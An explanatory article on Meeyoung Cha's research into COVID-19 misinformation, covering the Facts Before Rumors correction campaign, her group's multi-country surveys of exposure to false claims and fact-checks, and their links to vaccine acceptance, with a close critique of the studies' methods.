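# Meeyoung Cha's research on COVID-19 misinformation and the infodemic

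## The research group and the Facts Before Rumors campaign

Meeyoung Cha is a South Korean computer scientist who studies how true and false information spreads through online networks. During the COVID-19 pandemic she was an associate professor in the School of Computing at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon. She was also a chief investigator at the Institute for Basic Science (IBS), a state-funded research institute in the same city, where she led the Data Science Group. In March 2020 the group began Facts Before Rumors, a campaign to send corrections of false health claims to countries where the claims were not yet common. Cha and her co-authors later surveyed people in dozens of countries about the claims they had seen, and studied how people react to fact-checks.

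Cha is now a scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP) in Bochum, Germany, and holds joint positions at KAIST and IBS, according to the Max Planck Society's profile *Meeyoung Cha*. MPI-SP dates her appointment to December 2023.

Cha had studied rumours before the pandemic. Her curriculum vitae lists a 2013 paper on the features of rumour propagation in social media, a 2016 paper on detecting rumours in microblog posts with recurrent neural networks, which process a series of posts in order, and a 2017 paper on rumour detection over different lengths of time. This kind of detection relies on posts, so it can begin only once people are spreading a rumour. The pandemic campaign instead started from a list of rumours that had already been checked.

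### Infodemic, misinformation and fact-check

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the word "infodemic" in the first weeks of the outbreak. WHO's thirteenth *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) listed 14,557 confirmed cases as of 2 February, only 146 of them outside China. Dhal, in *Beware of massive coronavirus 'infodemic', WHO warns people*, quoted WHO's definition from that week: "an over-abundance of information – some accurate and some not". This excess makes it hard for people to find trustworthy sources and reliable guidance when they need them. On 15 February, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the Munich Security Conference that WHO was fighting an infodemic as well as an epidemic. *How to fight an infodemic* (Zarocostas, 2020) reported that WHO had by then set up a platform, the WHO Information Network for Epidemics, to pass tailored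 information to particular audiences.

WHO's definition of "infodemic" includes accurate information, but researchers often use the word more narrowly, as Cha's group did. In *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries*, Singh, Lima and colleagues (2022) describe the infodemic as an uncontrolled spread of potentially harmful misinformation. Their surveys measured only misinformation and corrections to it.

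Misinformation is a false or unsupported claim, whether or not the person who passes it on means to deceive. In a July 2020 blog post, the IBS Data Science Group (2020) used the word only for claims that are wrong by mistake and called deliberate falsehoods disinformation. That distinction is difficult to apply in a survey, because someone who has read that garlic prevents infection usually cannot tell whether whoever first wrote it believed it.

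A fact-check is a published verdict on whether a specific claim is true. The surveys used a rougher measure, asking people whether they had seen an official source confirm or deny the claim. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not define "official source", so one respondent may have been thinking of a health ministry and another of a television channel.

### A correction that arrives before the rumour

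The campaign began with an observation about timing. Rumours that had circulated widely in China and South Korea, the IBS Data Science Group wrote in its announcement, were starting to appear in countries where the outbreak itself was only beginning. Chinese and Korean fact-checkers had already dealt with many of them. Their verdicts, however, mostly stayed where they were, in languages that few people elsewhere could read. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Misinformation and Factchecks on the COVID-19 Pandemic in 35 Countries*, made this the central problem: local fact-checks existed, but they did not cross borders fast enough. (The second Cha is Chiyoung Cha, a nursing researcher at Ewha Womans University in Seoul.)

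If a rumour takes weeks to spread from one country to another, a translated correction can arrive first, so people would already know the claim is false when they encounter it. The group called this approach pre-emptive, whereas fact-checkers usually wait until a claim is popular before answering it.

The group moved quickly. Singh and colleagues collected their list of rumours on 18 March 2020. The encyclopedia article *Cha Meeyoung* cites a Korean science-news headline of 25 March about keeping false coronavirus news out of Southeast Asia and South America, and an IBS notice of 26 March announcing the campaign.

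The campaign's corrections probably came too late to get ahead of some claims. In the group's first survey, which ran from early April to mid-May, more than 82% of respondents had already seen at least part of the claim that the virus spreads only in cold, dry weather. The claim that eating eggs every day cures the disease had spread mainly in Asia, so a correction had a much better chance of reaching people elsewhere first.

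The surveys also cannot establish that rumours travelled outward from China, because they recorded whether people had seen a claim but did not trace where it came from. The weather claim could easily have arisen in several places at once, since Singh and colleagues note that public figures around the world said the virus would disappear as temperatures rose. A Chinese list would still have given useful warning of such a claim, but the claim's later appearance in Brazil or Kenya does not show that it spread there from China, or how long that took.

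### How the group chose its claims

The work started with a list of more than 200 rumours. Singh and colleagues took their rumours from DXY.cn, an online community for Chinese physicians and other health professionals, which kept a comprehensive list of rumours from Chinese social media. IBS says the campaign's list came from South Korea as well as China, while both survey articles mention only China.

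In the first round of filtering, two Chinese-speaking researchers removed duplicates, rumours unrelated to health (political conspiracies, for example) and claims about local topics. According to the campaign announcement, celebrity news was also excluded. For the second survey, Singh and colleagues removed redundant items and claims about lockdowns, which left 30 pieces of misinformation about health-related behaviour. They merged these into 11 claims and compared them with the verdicts published on WHO's Mythbusters pages and in the International Fact-Checking Network's coronavirus database.

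The group used different lists for different projects. The campaign had 15 messages, all on health practices, and each of the two multi-country surveys had its own set of 11 claims. A separate survey in South Korea, reported in *Anger contributes to the spread of COVID-19 misinformation* (Han, Cha and Lee, 2020), used 12 claims. In the supplemental appendix (Han and colleagues, 2020), the scores for believing and for sharing false claims both run from 0 to 12.

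The claims in the first multi-country survey were mostly home remedies and household precautions. Besides the weather and the eggs, they included these:

- People can test themselves for COVID-19 by holding their breath for ten seconds.
- Spraying alcohol or chlorine over the body kills the virus.
- Garlic, ginger, onion, sesame oil, probiotics, herbal remedies or aromatherapy can prevent infection.
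- Gargling with salt water or vinegar, or rinsing the nose with saline, can eliminate the virus.

Some of these claims are dangerous in themselves. Others do harm by giving people a reason to drop a precaution that works. In an early example from Korea, members of a church kept meeting after spraying salt water into one another's mouths, and Singh and colleagues link the belief that this protected them to tens of infections.

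For the second survey the group kept the weather claim almost word for word, along with one that hot-air dryers kill the virus. It split the gargling item into separate claims about salt water and apple cider vinegar, and it turned a claim that frequent drinking cures the disease into one that drinking water every 15 minutes prevents it. The other six claims were new:

- 5G mobile networks help to spread the coronavirus.
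- Existing drugs for malaria and HIV can help treat COVID-19.
- Standing in the sun can kill the virus.
- Pharmaceutical companies are spreading COVID-19 to profit from a vaccine.
- The vaccines in development are a form of population control.
- The vaccine is a means of implanting people with tracking microchips.

The last three, like the 5G claim, are conspiracy theories, a type of rumour the campaign had deliberately left out. The change made the second survey much more useful for studying attitudes to vaccination. However, the difference in average exposure between the two surveys does not represent a trend, because the averages cover different claims.

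The wording causes some smaller problems. The garlic item lists seven remedies in one sentence, so a respondent who had heard only about ginger could fairly answer that they had seen it in part. An item that lists many remedies will therefore tend to look more widespread than one that names only one. The mask item in the first survey ("Microwave, steam, blow-dry, or spray alcohol to clean used face masks") is an instruction, so it is not obvious what an official source would confirm or deny about it.

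The drugs claim is the hardest to classify. In March 2020 doctors were still testing malaria and HIV drugs on COVID-19 patients, and the clinical trial that Singh and colleagues cite against hydroxychloroquine, the malaria drug, was published in a journal only after their survey had closed. For much of that spring, "unproven" would have been a fairer verdict than "false". A campaign that issues corrections early faces this problem more often than one that waits, because there is the least evidence at the start of an outbreak. Facts Before Rumors largely avoided it by concentrating on claims about things like eggs and garlic, which could be judged with little new evidence.

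### Infographics, partners and reach

The campaign's main product was a set of infographics on the IBS website, each pairing a common claim with the facts. The group translated the 15 claims into what it called "various languages". The site also had an infographic on the science of handwashing, a page on alcohol and COVID-19, and a quiz that tested how well visitors recognised rumours. KAIST and Ewha Womans University were partners, and the announcement included a call for outside volunteers.

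The group's second survey ran in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. For French and Spanish, the researchers started with Google Translate and then paid online workers, at least 18 native speakers for each language, to refine the text over three rounds. Volunteers at a lead author's institution translated the survey into Portuguese and Arabic. Singh and colleagues list the lack of Chinese, Indic and Slavic versions among the survey's limitations.

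The Institute for Basic Science (IBS) reported on its campaign page, *Facts Before Rumors*, that the campaign had more than 50,000 participants as of November 2020. In April 2022, the IBS Data Science Group again gave a figure of 50,000 people, this time across 151 countries, and added that WHO had invited Cha to present the campaign at a conference on managing infodemics. Reaching 50,000 people is respectable for a small research group working in a hurry, but it averages about 330 people per country, far too few to slow a rumour nationwide unless they passed the corrections on to many others.

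It is also unclear whether the 50,000 people took part in the campaign, the survey, or both. Singh and colleagues write that the campaign brought accurate information to over 50,000 individuals. Later in the same article, they write that their survey, which they advertised on Facebook, reached over 50,000 people, and they describe the survey data as coming from the campaign. The two figures may count many of the same people. If so, much of the campaign's audience was people who clicked on an advertisement for a questionnaire, and it is unknown how closely they looked at the infographics.

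Neither survey article tests whether the campaign changed people's beliefs, and IBS's own accounts give only numbers of people and countries. A test would have needed a comparison. For instance, the researchers could have shown the infographics to a random half of the visitors from a country that a rumour had barely reached, then asked both halves some weeks later whether they had met the claim and how believable they found it. The surveys asked about fact-checks from any source, so their results cannot be used to evaluate this campaign. Cha and colleagues also found that people who had seen more of the false claims saw more benefit in sharing fact-checks, which suggests demand for corrections but does not show how well they work. Support for Facts Before Rumors therefore has to come from general evidence about correcting claims in advance.

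### The group's studies

The surveys were the more informative part of the project, and the group supplemented them with other kinds of studies. Cha's curriculum vitae lists an analysis of Twitter discussion in four Asian countries (Park, Han and colleagues), an experiment on how users respond to fact-checking messages (Park, Park and colleagues), and a study of whom people blame for online misinformation (Lima, Han and Cha). The table gives the data collection date for the two multi-country surveys and the publication date for the rest.

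| Study | Date | Sample | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | April–May 2020 | 1,257 people in 85 countries; analysis limited to the 35 countries with at least 15 respondents | Had people seen 11 false claims, and fact-checks of them? |
| Singh and colleagues | June–July 2020 | About 18,400 people in 40 countries | Had people seen 11 false claims and fact-checks of them, how believable were the claims, and would people accept a vaccine? |
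| Han and colleagues | September 2020 | 513 adults in South Korea | Does anger contribute to believing and sharing false claims? |
| Park, Han and colleagues | March 2021 | Tweets from four Asian countries | What did people discuss on Twitter during the outbreak? |
| Park, Park and colleagues | April 2021 | Participants in an experiment | How do fact-checking messages affect users' experience and perception? |
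| Lima and colleagues | 2022 | Members of the public | Whom do people hold responsible for online misinformation? |

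## How far false claims and fact-checks travelled

In both of the group's multi-country surveys, the false claims reached far more people than the corrections. Claims about home remedies reached more people in poorer countries, but in the second survey some other kinds of claim did not.

### The first survey

Cha and colleagues recruited people through their own social media accounts and through Pollfish, a company that places questionnaires inside mobile apps and offers users rewards such as extra lives in a game. For each of the 11 claims, the 1,257 participants were asked whether they had come across the claim, whether they had come across a fact-check of it, and whether a fact-check would benefit their community. Each person therefore gave 33 answers, which accounts for the article's total of more than 41,000 responses.

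The researchers used a convenience sample, surveying whoever was easy to reach. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and only nine were 65 or older. In a country with 15 respondents, the minimum for the analysis, one person's answer can change the figure for a single claim by almost seven percentage points. Averaging over 11 claims makes a country's overall figure steadier, but it is still based on very few people.

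The researchers compared each country's average exposure with its gross domestic product (GDP) per capita using a Spearman correlation, which ranks the countries by income and by exposure and compares the two rankings. A value of -1 would mean that exposure fell with every step up in income, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The result was -0.72, a strong correlation. Small samples alone are unlikely to have produced it, because random error usually weakens a correlation. An earlier version of the article by Cha and colleagues, with 1,451 respondents, gave almost the same value, -0.742. The more serious danger is an error that varies with national income, such as a difference between rich and poor countries in who answers online surveys.

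### What the 0.64 means

Cha and colleagues also report that exposure to fact-checks rose with exposure to false claims in a "sublinear" way, with a coefficient of 0.64. They give no equation or graph, and the coefficient could mean two different things.

The researchers themselves treat the figure of 0.64 as a slope. If the share of people who have seen the claims is one percentage point higher in one country than in another, the share who have seen a fact-check is 0.64 points higher. For example, if 40% of people in one country have seen the claims and 20% have seen fact-checks, the slope predicts that about 33% have seen fact-checks in a country where 60% have seen the claims.

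However, "sublinear" usually describes a power law, in which 0.64 would be an exponent. Claim exposure is 1.5 times as high in the second country, so fact-check exposure would be about 1.3 times as high (1.5^0.64). That gives 26% instead of 33%.

The slope reading is better supported, since it is the only one the researchers describe in words. They call the coefficient "marginally more than half", which fits the 0.552 in the earlier version better than 0.64. But a straight line is not sublinear, and the choice of reading affects the conclusion. In this example, fact-checks reach half as many people as the claims do in the first country. In the second, they reach 55% as many if 0.64 is a slope and 43% as many if it is an exponent. The gap widens either way, from 20 percentage points to about 27 or 34, respectively. So the most exposed countries probably did have more people who had seen a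 claim without a correction, but the reach of corrections relative to claims may not have been lower there.

Under either reading, the coefficient compares countries, so it does not mean that 64% of the people who saw a claim also saw a fact-check. It also cannot support the article's statement that fact-checks spread more slowly, because each person answered only once.

### The second survey

For their larger survey, Singh and colleagues recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, with separate campaigns for four age groups in each country. About 44,000 people clicked through to the questionnaire and about 18,400 completed it, at a cost of $8,550, or less than 50 cents per completed questionnaire.

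The median country had 464 respondents, a great improvement on the first survey, but the numbers were uneven. A table in the preprint by Singh and colleagues lists 31 people in Bahrain and 1,086 in Argentina. The researchers aimed for at least 100 in every country but fell short in six. Some of the survey's most striking regional results came from two of those six, Saudi Arabia (76 respondents) and Papua New Guinea (51).

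People who answer a Facebook advertisement differ from the general population, so the researchers reweighted the answers by a method called raking. If women are half of a country's adults but only a quarter of its respondents, each woman's answers get a weight of two and each man's get a weight of two-thirds. These weights may distort the age distribution, so the researchers adjust them by age, then by sex again, and repeat until both age and sex match the United Nations' population estimates.

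Raking works well if, for example, the young men who answered resemble the young men who did not. The researchers weighted only by age and sex, so raking could not correct for differences in education, wealth or interest in the pandemic. Weighting by education would have been hard anyway. Between 33% and 59% of respondents in the Spanish-speaking countries reported a graduate degree, compared with 11% to 16% in the Portuguese-speaking ones, which suggests that the translated questions differed slightly in meaning.

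The table gives the weighted results. The last column is the Spearman correlation between a country's GDP per capita and its exposure to the claim, so a negative number means more people had seen the claim in poorer countries.

| Claim | Had seen the claim | Had seen an official source confirm or deny it | Correlation with GDP per capita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria and HIV drugs can help treat COVID-19 | 84.2% | 48.6% | No clear link |
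| The virus spreads only in cold, dry weather | 77.1% | 40.3% | -0.676 |
| The vaccine will implant tracking microchips | 60.7% | 25% or less | No clear link |
| 5G networks help to spread the virus | 60% | 25% or less | 0.515 |
| The vaccines are a form of population control | 57.6% | 25% or less | No clear link |
| Drug companies are spreading the virus for profit | 55.7% | 25% or less | No clear link |
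| Standing in the sun kills the virus | 54.7% | 25% or less | -0.532 |
| Drinking water every 15 minutes prevents infection | 44.3% | 25% or less | -0.700 |
| Apple cider vinegar kills the virus in the throat | 34.9% | 25% or less | -0.466 |
| Hot-air dryers kill the virus | 27.4% | 25% or less | -0.347 |
| Gargling with salt water prevents infection | About 90% in Saudi Arabia and Iraq, about 20% in Sweden and Finland | 25% or less | -0.463 |

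For the ten claims with an overall figure, average exposure was about 56% for the claims and at most 29% for the fact-checks, so the fact-checks reached at most about half as many people. Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, partly by comparing the areas of two shapes on a radar chart. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because if every fact-check had reached half as many people as its claim, the inner shape would have only a quarter of the outer shape's area.

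The researchers asked whether people had seen a claim in the last month, but whether they had *ever* seen an official source confirm or deny it. Confirmations counted as well as denials, which matters most for the drugs claim. Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, then presidents of the United States and Brazil, had both promoted hydroxychloroquine, so some of the 48.6% may have been remembering an endorsement. Someone who had read a correction in a newspaper or heard one from a friend might reasonably have answered no. The survey is therefore a better guide to the reach of official statements than of corrections in general.

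A smaller result supports sending corrections early. The less common a claim was, the more benefit respondents saw in fact-checks of it (correlation -0.745). The comparison covers only 11 claims, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from -0.972 to -0.120.

### National income and exposure

Cha and colleagues concluded from the first survey that the infodemic was hitting poorer countries hardest. The second survey supports a narrower statement. Respondents in poorer countries had seen more of the home remedies, and more of the claims about heat and weather. The 5G claim had the opposite pattern, and the claims about vaccines and existing drugs showed no clear difference. (With 40 countries, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 would not count as statistically significant, so there may have been small differences.)

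The claims in the first survey were mostly remedies and precautions from Chinese social media. If remedies circulate more in poorer countries, an average over these claims will show more misinformation there. A list of conspiracy theories collected in the United States might well have given a different result.

The pattern for remedies looks real, because it appeared in two surveys that recruited people in different ways and had only 18 countries in common. A greater willingness among respondents in poorer countries to say they had seen any claim probably doesn't explain it, since their figures for the 5G and vaccine claims should then have been higher too.

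Recall is still a problem because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a person may have learned of a claim from a news report debunking it. This could account for part of the 5G result. Arsonists had set fire to 5G masts in the United Kingdom in early April, according to a June 2020 post by the IBS Data Science Group. A British respondent who had followed that news would correctly say they had heard the claim, even if they had never met anyone promoting it.

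Cha's respondents were asked about specific claims, so they could report having seen one without recognising it as false. Surveys on this subject often have the weakness of leaving that judgement to respondents. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey reported by Euronews (2026), for example, 36% of people in the EU said they were often or very often exposed to disinformation and fake news, as they themselves defined it.

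The samples are a more serious weakness. Internet users in Ethiopia are a smaller and less typical part of the population than internet users in Sweden, so the surveys may be comparing different groups within each society. Cha and colleagues infer that respondents from different countries belonged to similar economic classes because they rated their finances as close to "fair" on average. This inference is unconvincing because people tend to judge their finances against those of their neighbours.

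Singh and colleagues answer the concern about self-selection by citing earlier studies that found no major bias in Facebook samples, particularly after weighting. One comparison they describe used the US census, so it is weak evidence about samples from countries such as Niger or Yemen. They also cite research in which people did not overstate their compliance with COVID-19 rules to look good. That research suggests respondents are honest, but it does not show that they accurately remember which rumours they have seen. The researchers accept that their results are not strictly representative of the world population, and that Facebook users may encounter more rumours than other people.

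Even with perfect samples, the correlation would not show that low income was the cause. GDP per capita varies with language, region, internet access and health care, and Singh and colleagues use it partly as a stand-in for health infrastructure. They also found that neighbouring countries had similar exposure, so the 40 countries provide less independent evidence than 40 unrelated countries would. The claim about gargling with salt water may have been common in Iraq and Saudi Arabia because both countries are poorer than Sweden, or because rumours spread easily among people who share a language.

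National averages also do not show that poor individuals saw more false claims. Within a poor country, better-off people may see more of them because they spend more time online. Later research on individuals is mostly about belief in false claims. *Socioeconomic, Informational, and Attitudinal Predictors of Misinformation Belief* (2025) used 30 false stories in Spain, Portugal, the United States and India, and found that in all four countries, people who relied more on social media were more likely to believe them. In the United States, this link was strongest among people who were very interested in politics.

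Few independent studies compare countries, and those that do measure other things. *Prevalence and source analysis of COVID-19 misinformation in 138 countries* analysed 9,657 items that 94 organisations had fact-checked. India accounted for 15.9% of them, the United States for 9.7%, Brazil for 8.6% and Spain for 8.0%. These include both rich and poorer countries, and Spain had far more items per person than India. But these counts depend heavily on how many fact-checkers a country has and what they check, so they neither confirm nor refute the surveys. Pew Research Center's *False information online as a threat* (2025) found widespread concern about false information in both high- and middle-income countries, but it measured concern rather than exposure.

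### Tweets in four languages

For *COVID-19 Discourse on Twitter in Four Asian Countries* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021), the group collected about 3.4 million tweets from January to March 2020: 1.45 million in Korean, 1.37 million in Hindi, 460,000 in Farsi and 88,000 in Vietnamese. They searched for terms such as "corona" and "Wuhan pneumonia" in each language and used the languages as proxies for South Korea, India, Iran and Vietnam. This is only approximate, because many Farsi speakers live outside Iran and many Indians tweet in English or in other Indian languages.

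The researchers divided the three months into phases based on public attention rather than the stages governments had announced. For each day they calculated how much the number of tweets had risen since the day before (its velocity) and how much that rise had grown (its acceleration). They used each country's values around its first confirmed case as thresholds. A new phase began when a surge was just starting, meaning that velocity was positive but still below its threshold and acceleration was above its threshold. The preprint *Risk Communication in Asian Countries* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2020) lists South Korea's thresholds as 274 tweets a day for velocity and 109 for acceleration.

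Within each phase, the researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. People who knew the language and Twitter then read the 1,000 most retweeted tweets and the 30 most likely words for each main topic, labelled the topic, and merged similar ones. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.766, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

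| Country | Original tweets per day, phase by phase | Topics after merging, phase by phase |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 28; 5,244; 17,796; 13,096 | 1; 8; 5; 11 |
| Iran | 386; 5,272 | 3; 6 |
| Vietnam | 7; 219; 687; 1,239; 1,090; 1,224 | 1; 2; 4; 7; 10; 2 |
| India | 270; 4,261; 58,925 | 3; 5; 9 |

Park and colleagues conclude that topics became less diverse as people tweeted more. The clearest example is South Korea between 13 February and 9 March, when the outbreak was at its worst and people talked mainly about politics and celebrities. When tweet volume fell, the number of topics rose from 5 to 11. But in India and Iran the number of topics increased with tweet volume, as it mostly did in Vietnam until the last phase. The researchers say that India and Iran had too few phases to show a trend, so the general conclusion rests largely on South Korea.

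Their retweet figures are more consistent. In all four countries, retweets per original tweet peaked in the busiest phase, reaching almost 12 in South Korea. Park and colleagues suggest that this ratio could serve as a warning of coming waves of misinformation. They did not test the idea, and a rise in retweets could just as easily come from people passing on official advice.

Official epidemic phases did not match public attention well. In South Korea, tweets jumped on 18 February, after the country's 31st confirmed case, which was linked to a religious group in Daegu. The government's phases lagged behind. In Iran, tweets peaked on 25 February and then declined while cases kept rising. In Vietnam, tweets reached a new peak in late February, when there were no new cases. The researchers compared graphs and did not use a statistical test, but these mismatches are large enough to see. The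 time when a health agency raises its alert level may therefore not be when most people are looking for information.

Misinformation was much more prominent in the Hindi tweets than in those from the other three countries. According to Park and colleagues, rumours made up a large part of the discussion in India from the end of January, and hateful content and misinformation remained common in March, as tweet volume surged. The difference between countries does not fit a simple link between low income and misinformation, since Vietnam was also relatively poor, though the Vietnamese sample was small. The study labelled whole topics, so its results don't show what proportion of individual tweets was false.

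### Wikipedia, and the missing route

The group used Wikipedia to study what people wanted to know. Jung, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Open data and COVID-19*, tracked traffic to 878 English-language pages. Pages about the virus drew the most views until the end of February, after which readers turned more to pages about local outbreaks. Jung, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Information flow on COVID-19 over Wikipedia*, compared 11 languages and found that interests tended to be more similar where languages had cultural or geographical ties, as with Spanish and Portuguese or Korean and Chinese. This agrees with the regional similarities in the second survey. Page views show what information people looked for, but not which false claims they had met elsewhere.

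None of these studies traced a claim from one platform to another. Cha and colleagues did not ask whether people had seen a claim on social media or in traditional media, and the Twitter study covered only Twitter. To test the idea behind Facts Before Rumors, researchers would need to record when the same claim appeared on Chinese social media and when it later appeared on platforms and messaging apps in other countries. Those dates would also show how many days or weeks fact-checkers have to publish a correction there before the claim arrives.

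## Why people believed and shared false claims, and the link to vaccination

Most respondents to the group's 40-country survey did not find the false claims convincing, even claims that more than half had seen. But people who found the false claims about vaccines believable were much less willing to accept a vaccine.

### How believable the claims seemed

Singh and colleagues asked respondents how believable each claim seemed, and scored the answers from -2 ("Not believable at all") to 2 ("Very believable"), with "I am not sure" in the middle. They avoided asking directly whether respondents believed the claims, because they expected some to say no to make a good impression. The indirect wording may not help much, since someone embarrassed to believe that vinegar kills the virus may be just as embarrassed to call the idea believable. It is also a weaker test of belief, because a person can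 find a claim plausible without accepting it.

On average across countries, 22% of respondents leaned towards believing the claims. The figure was above 31% in Yemen, Algeria, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia, and 7.4% in Sweden and Finland. The article's abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 6% to 37%. Singh and colleagues judged from a chart that people in poorer countries generally found the claims more believable, especially those about home remedies such as gargling. They suggest limited health literacy and poor access to health care as possible reasons, but they did not measure either.

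Language may explain part of the gap. The four countries with the highest figures are all Arabic-speaking, so a small difference in meaning between the Arabic and English versions of "believable" could have raised all four figures. The survey had no Swedish or Finnish version, so most respondents in Sweden and Finland presumably answered in English, and people comfortable doing that are probably better educated than average.

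The 5G claim had the lowest average score, -1.307, although most respondents had seen it. In their preprint, Singh and colleagues reported that 13% of people found it believable. The claim about malaria and HIV drugs was the only one with a positive average, at 0.190. The other ten all averaged below -0.5.

People who had seen more of the claims tended to find them more believable. Each additional claim seen was associated with an average score 0.098 points higher, so someone who had seen all 11 would score about 1.1 points higher than a similar person who had seen none. Repetition may make a claim more convincing, or people who find such claims convincing may come across more of them and remember them better.

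Part of this relationship reflects differences between countries. When the researchers allowed each country its own baseline, the coefficient for exposure fell by about a third, from 0.075 to 0.051. Both coefficients are for people who had seen no fact-checks, so they are lower than the average of 0.098. Across the whole sample, people who felt more threatened by the pandemic found the claims more believable, but within countries, those who felt more threatened found them less believable. Singh and colleagues write in the preprint that all their models gave similar results, which is true of exposure but not of perceived threat.

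Overall, seeing fact-checks was only weakly related to believability, with each one associated with a 0.010-point decrease. The preprint's supplementary tables help explain why. Among people who had seen few of the claims, those who had seen more fact-checks found the claims less believable. This relationship was weaker among people who had seen more claims, and disappeared at about seven claims. Some people who had seen many claims may have counted officials' endorsements as fact-checks, along with corrections.

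### The status of the drugs claim

Respondents had good reason to be unsure about the drugs claim, because the survey ran from 18 June to 13 July 2020, just as the evidence was changing. In June, the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not helped hospital patients, and then that the HIV drug combination lopinavir-ritonavir had not either.

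The claim was also broad, since it specified neither a drug nor which patients would benefit. By the end of the survey, it was reasonable to judge the claim false for hydroxychloroquine in hospital patients, but not yet false as a whole. An average score just above "I am not sure" is therefore poor evidence that people were gullible.

Without the drugs claim, the 22% average would be lower and the public would look less credulous. The claim affects the vaccination results less, because Singh and colleagues also analysed the three vaccine claims separately. In that analysis, they put the drugs claim in a "do it yourself" group with gargling, vinegar and drinking water, which is odd because the drugs are prescription medicines.

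### Vaccine acceptance

The researchers also asked whether people would accept a COVID-19 vaccine, which did not yet exist. They counted "I don't know" as not accepting, so their results cover hesitation as well as refusal. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and adjusted for age, sex, education, finances, health, past vaccination and perceived threat.

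The table gives average marginal effects, the average change in the predicted probability of acceptance when one variable rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. For example, the article's figure of -0.128 for believability across all claims means a fall of 12.8 percentage points. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Claims | Each additional claim seen | Each additional point of believability | Each additional fact-check seen |
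|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 claims | -0.4 | -12.8 | +1.6 |
| Vaccines (3 claims) | -3.5 | -12.0 | +3.2 |
| 5G (1 claim) | -2.5 | -0.2* | +0.7* |
| Home remedies and existing drugs (4 claims) | +2.4 | +0.1* | +0.5* |
| Heat and weather (3 claims) | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.9* |

The link between exposure to false claims and vaccine acceptance depended on the subject of the claims. People who had seen more claims about home remedies were slightly more willing to accept a vaccine. Singh and colleagues suggest that these people were perhaps worried about the virus and looking for any protection. Exposure looks almost irrelevant when all 11 claims are combined because the positive and negative relationships largely cancel out.

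Suppose someone has seen all three vaccine rumours but no fact-checks of them. Their predicted probability of accepting a vaccine is about 10.5 points lower (3 × 3.5) than that of a similar person who has seen neither. If they have also seen fact-checks of all three, the prediction rises by 9.6 points (3 × 3.2), which leaves a gap of only 0.9 points. (These sums are approximate, because in a logistic model the effect of each extra claim depends on the starting probability.)

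Singh and colleagues suggest that fact-checks could nearly offset exposure to misinformation, but few respondents had seen enough fact-checks for that. The average respondent had seen about 1.7 of the three vaccine rumours and at most 0.75 of the fact-checks. At those levels, the predicted loss from the rumours is about 6.1 points and the predicted gain from the fact-checks is at most 2.4.

The table measures exposure and believability in different units, so it does not show that believability matters three or four times as much. Exposure is a count of claims, while believability is an average score on a scale four points wide, where one full point is a big change. Over their full ranges, exposure to the vaccine rumours corresponds to a difference of about 10 points in acceptance, and believability to more than 40. Believability still has the stronger relationship, but hardly anyone moves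 from one end of its scale to the other. Comparing typical differences between respondents would be fairer, but this requires each variable's standard deviation, which the tables do not give.

The model may also understate the role of exposure, because it compares people who find the claims equally believable and so leaves out any effect that exposure has by making claims more believable. If the relationships were causal, each additional claim would raise average believability by 0.098 points, which would lower acceptance by about 1.3 points (0.098 × 12.8). Adding the 0.4 points shown in the table gives about 1.7 points per claim, roughly four times the table's figure.

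### Did the rumours cause hesitancy?

The survey cannot show whether believing false claims made people less willing to be vaccinated, because it recorded beliefs and intentions at the same time. Someone who already opposed vaccination might follow accounts that post vaccine rumours, remember those posts and find them believable. Distrust of governments or drug companies could also produce both the belief and the reluctance. For claims about vaccines, the two are hard to separate even in principle, since believing that a vaccine contains a tracking microchip almost implies not wanting it.

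National differences are a less likely explanation, because the vaccine results barely changed when the researchers gave each country its own baseline. But they did not measure political views or trust. Roozenbeek, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, partly filled this gap with surveys in the UK, Ireland, the United States, Spain and Mexico. They controlled for political ideology, numeracy and trust in scientists, and still found that people who rated false claims as more reliable were less willing to get vaccinated. This makes it harder to attribute the link to distrust alone, but these surveys also measured beliefs and willingness to vaccinate at the same time, and one of their six false statements described a plot to enforce vaccination.

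In the preprint of their 40-country article, Singh and colleagues wrote that exposure to misinformation "influences vaccination decisions", but in the published version they wrote more carefully that it "is associated with" those decisions.

Randomised experiments can test cause and effect because chance decides who sees the misinformation. Loomba and colleagues (2021) ran one in the UK and the US in September 2020, showing some participants false posts about COVID-19 vaccines and others factual information. Beforehand, according to the University of Washington, 54.1% of the UK participants and 42.5% of the US participants said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. Among those people, the misinformation reduced the intention to get vaccinated by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US.

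False posts can therefore put some people off a vaccine, at least for a while. But this kind of experiment reveals less about ordinary life, where people choose what to read and see it among many other posts. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the study could not replicate a real social media platform.

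Other experiments have had mixed results. In one, false information slightly reduced intentions to vaccinate but had no effect on other intentions. The American Psychological Association (APA), which describes this experiment in its consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small. It also cites a study of US counties in early 2021, in which the amount of vaccine misinformation that Twitter users shared predicted changes in hesitancy two to six days later. The timing is consistent with misinformation affecting hesitancy, although a local news story could have prompted both the sharing and the changes in hesitancy.

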